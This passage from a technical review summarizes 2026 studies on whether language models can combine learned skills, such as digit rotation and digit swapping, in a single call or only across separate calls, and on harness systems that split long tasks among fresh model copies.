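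*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) comes closer to testing combinations, although its models are older and much smaller. The researchers taught skills to versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with up to 7 billion parameters. Each skill was a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input, while the model's weights stayed fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328.

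With both blocks in one prompt, no model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy on the combinations. When the models applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second skill in a separate call, their averages ranged from 88.2% to 100%. The models could therefore carry out each step but usually failed to do both at once.

Skills that perform the same operation were also not interchangeable. The researchers retrained skills alongside fixed partner skills, then replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% by itself. The median accuracy of the combinations fell from 98.0% to 12.7% in the smallest Qwen model and from 95.3% to 0.5% in the next larger one. If a skill were simply a direction that combined freely with others, the replacements should have worked. But these blocks come from separate training runs and may not use the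 directions that a model forms in ordinary training, so the result is only indirect evidence about concept parts.

The same researchers also described skills in text, with a procedure and two worked examples for each. This is closer to in-context learning, although the prompt also gave the order of the steps. Each skill edited the name or the total in a record. When the two edits concerned different fields, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did about as well in one call as in two for 16 of 18 pairs. When both edits changed the total and their order mattered, it did clearly worse in one call for all six pairs. This fits Xu and colleagues' distinction between separable and sequential combinations, although the tasks and the way of presenting them were different.

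Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) also divide the work between calls in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They describe language models as still unreliable at combining familiar tasks, although some of the studies they cite date from 2022 and 2023. In their system, a model writes a program that splits a long problem into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, so that every copy gets a kind of problem it can already solve.

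They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this system on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Its performance on the long versions rose along with its performance in training, while the same model without the system improved less. In this system, the program combines the steps, and the network only has to divide the task suitably and solve the pieces. Success therefore doesn't require the network to combine tasks within a single prediction or to represent them as vectors that add.
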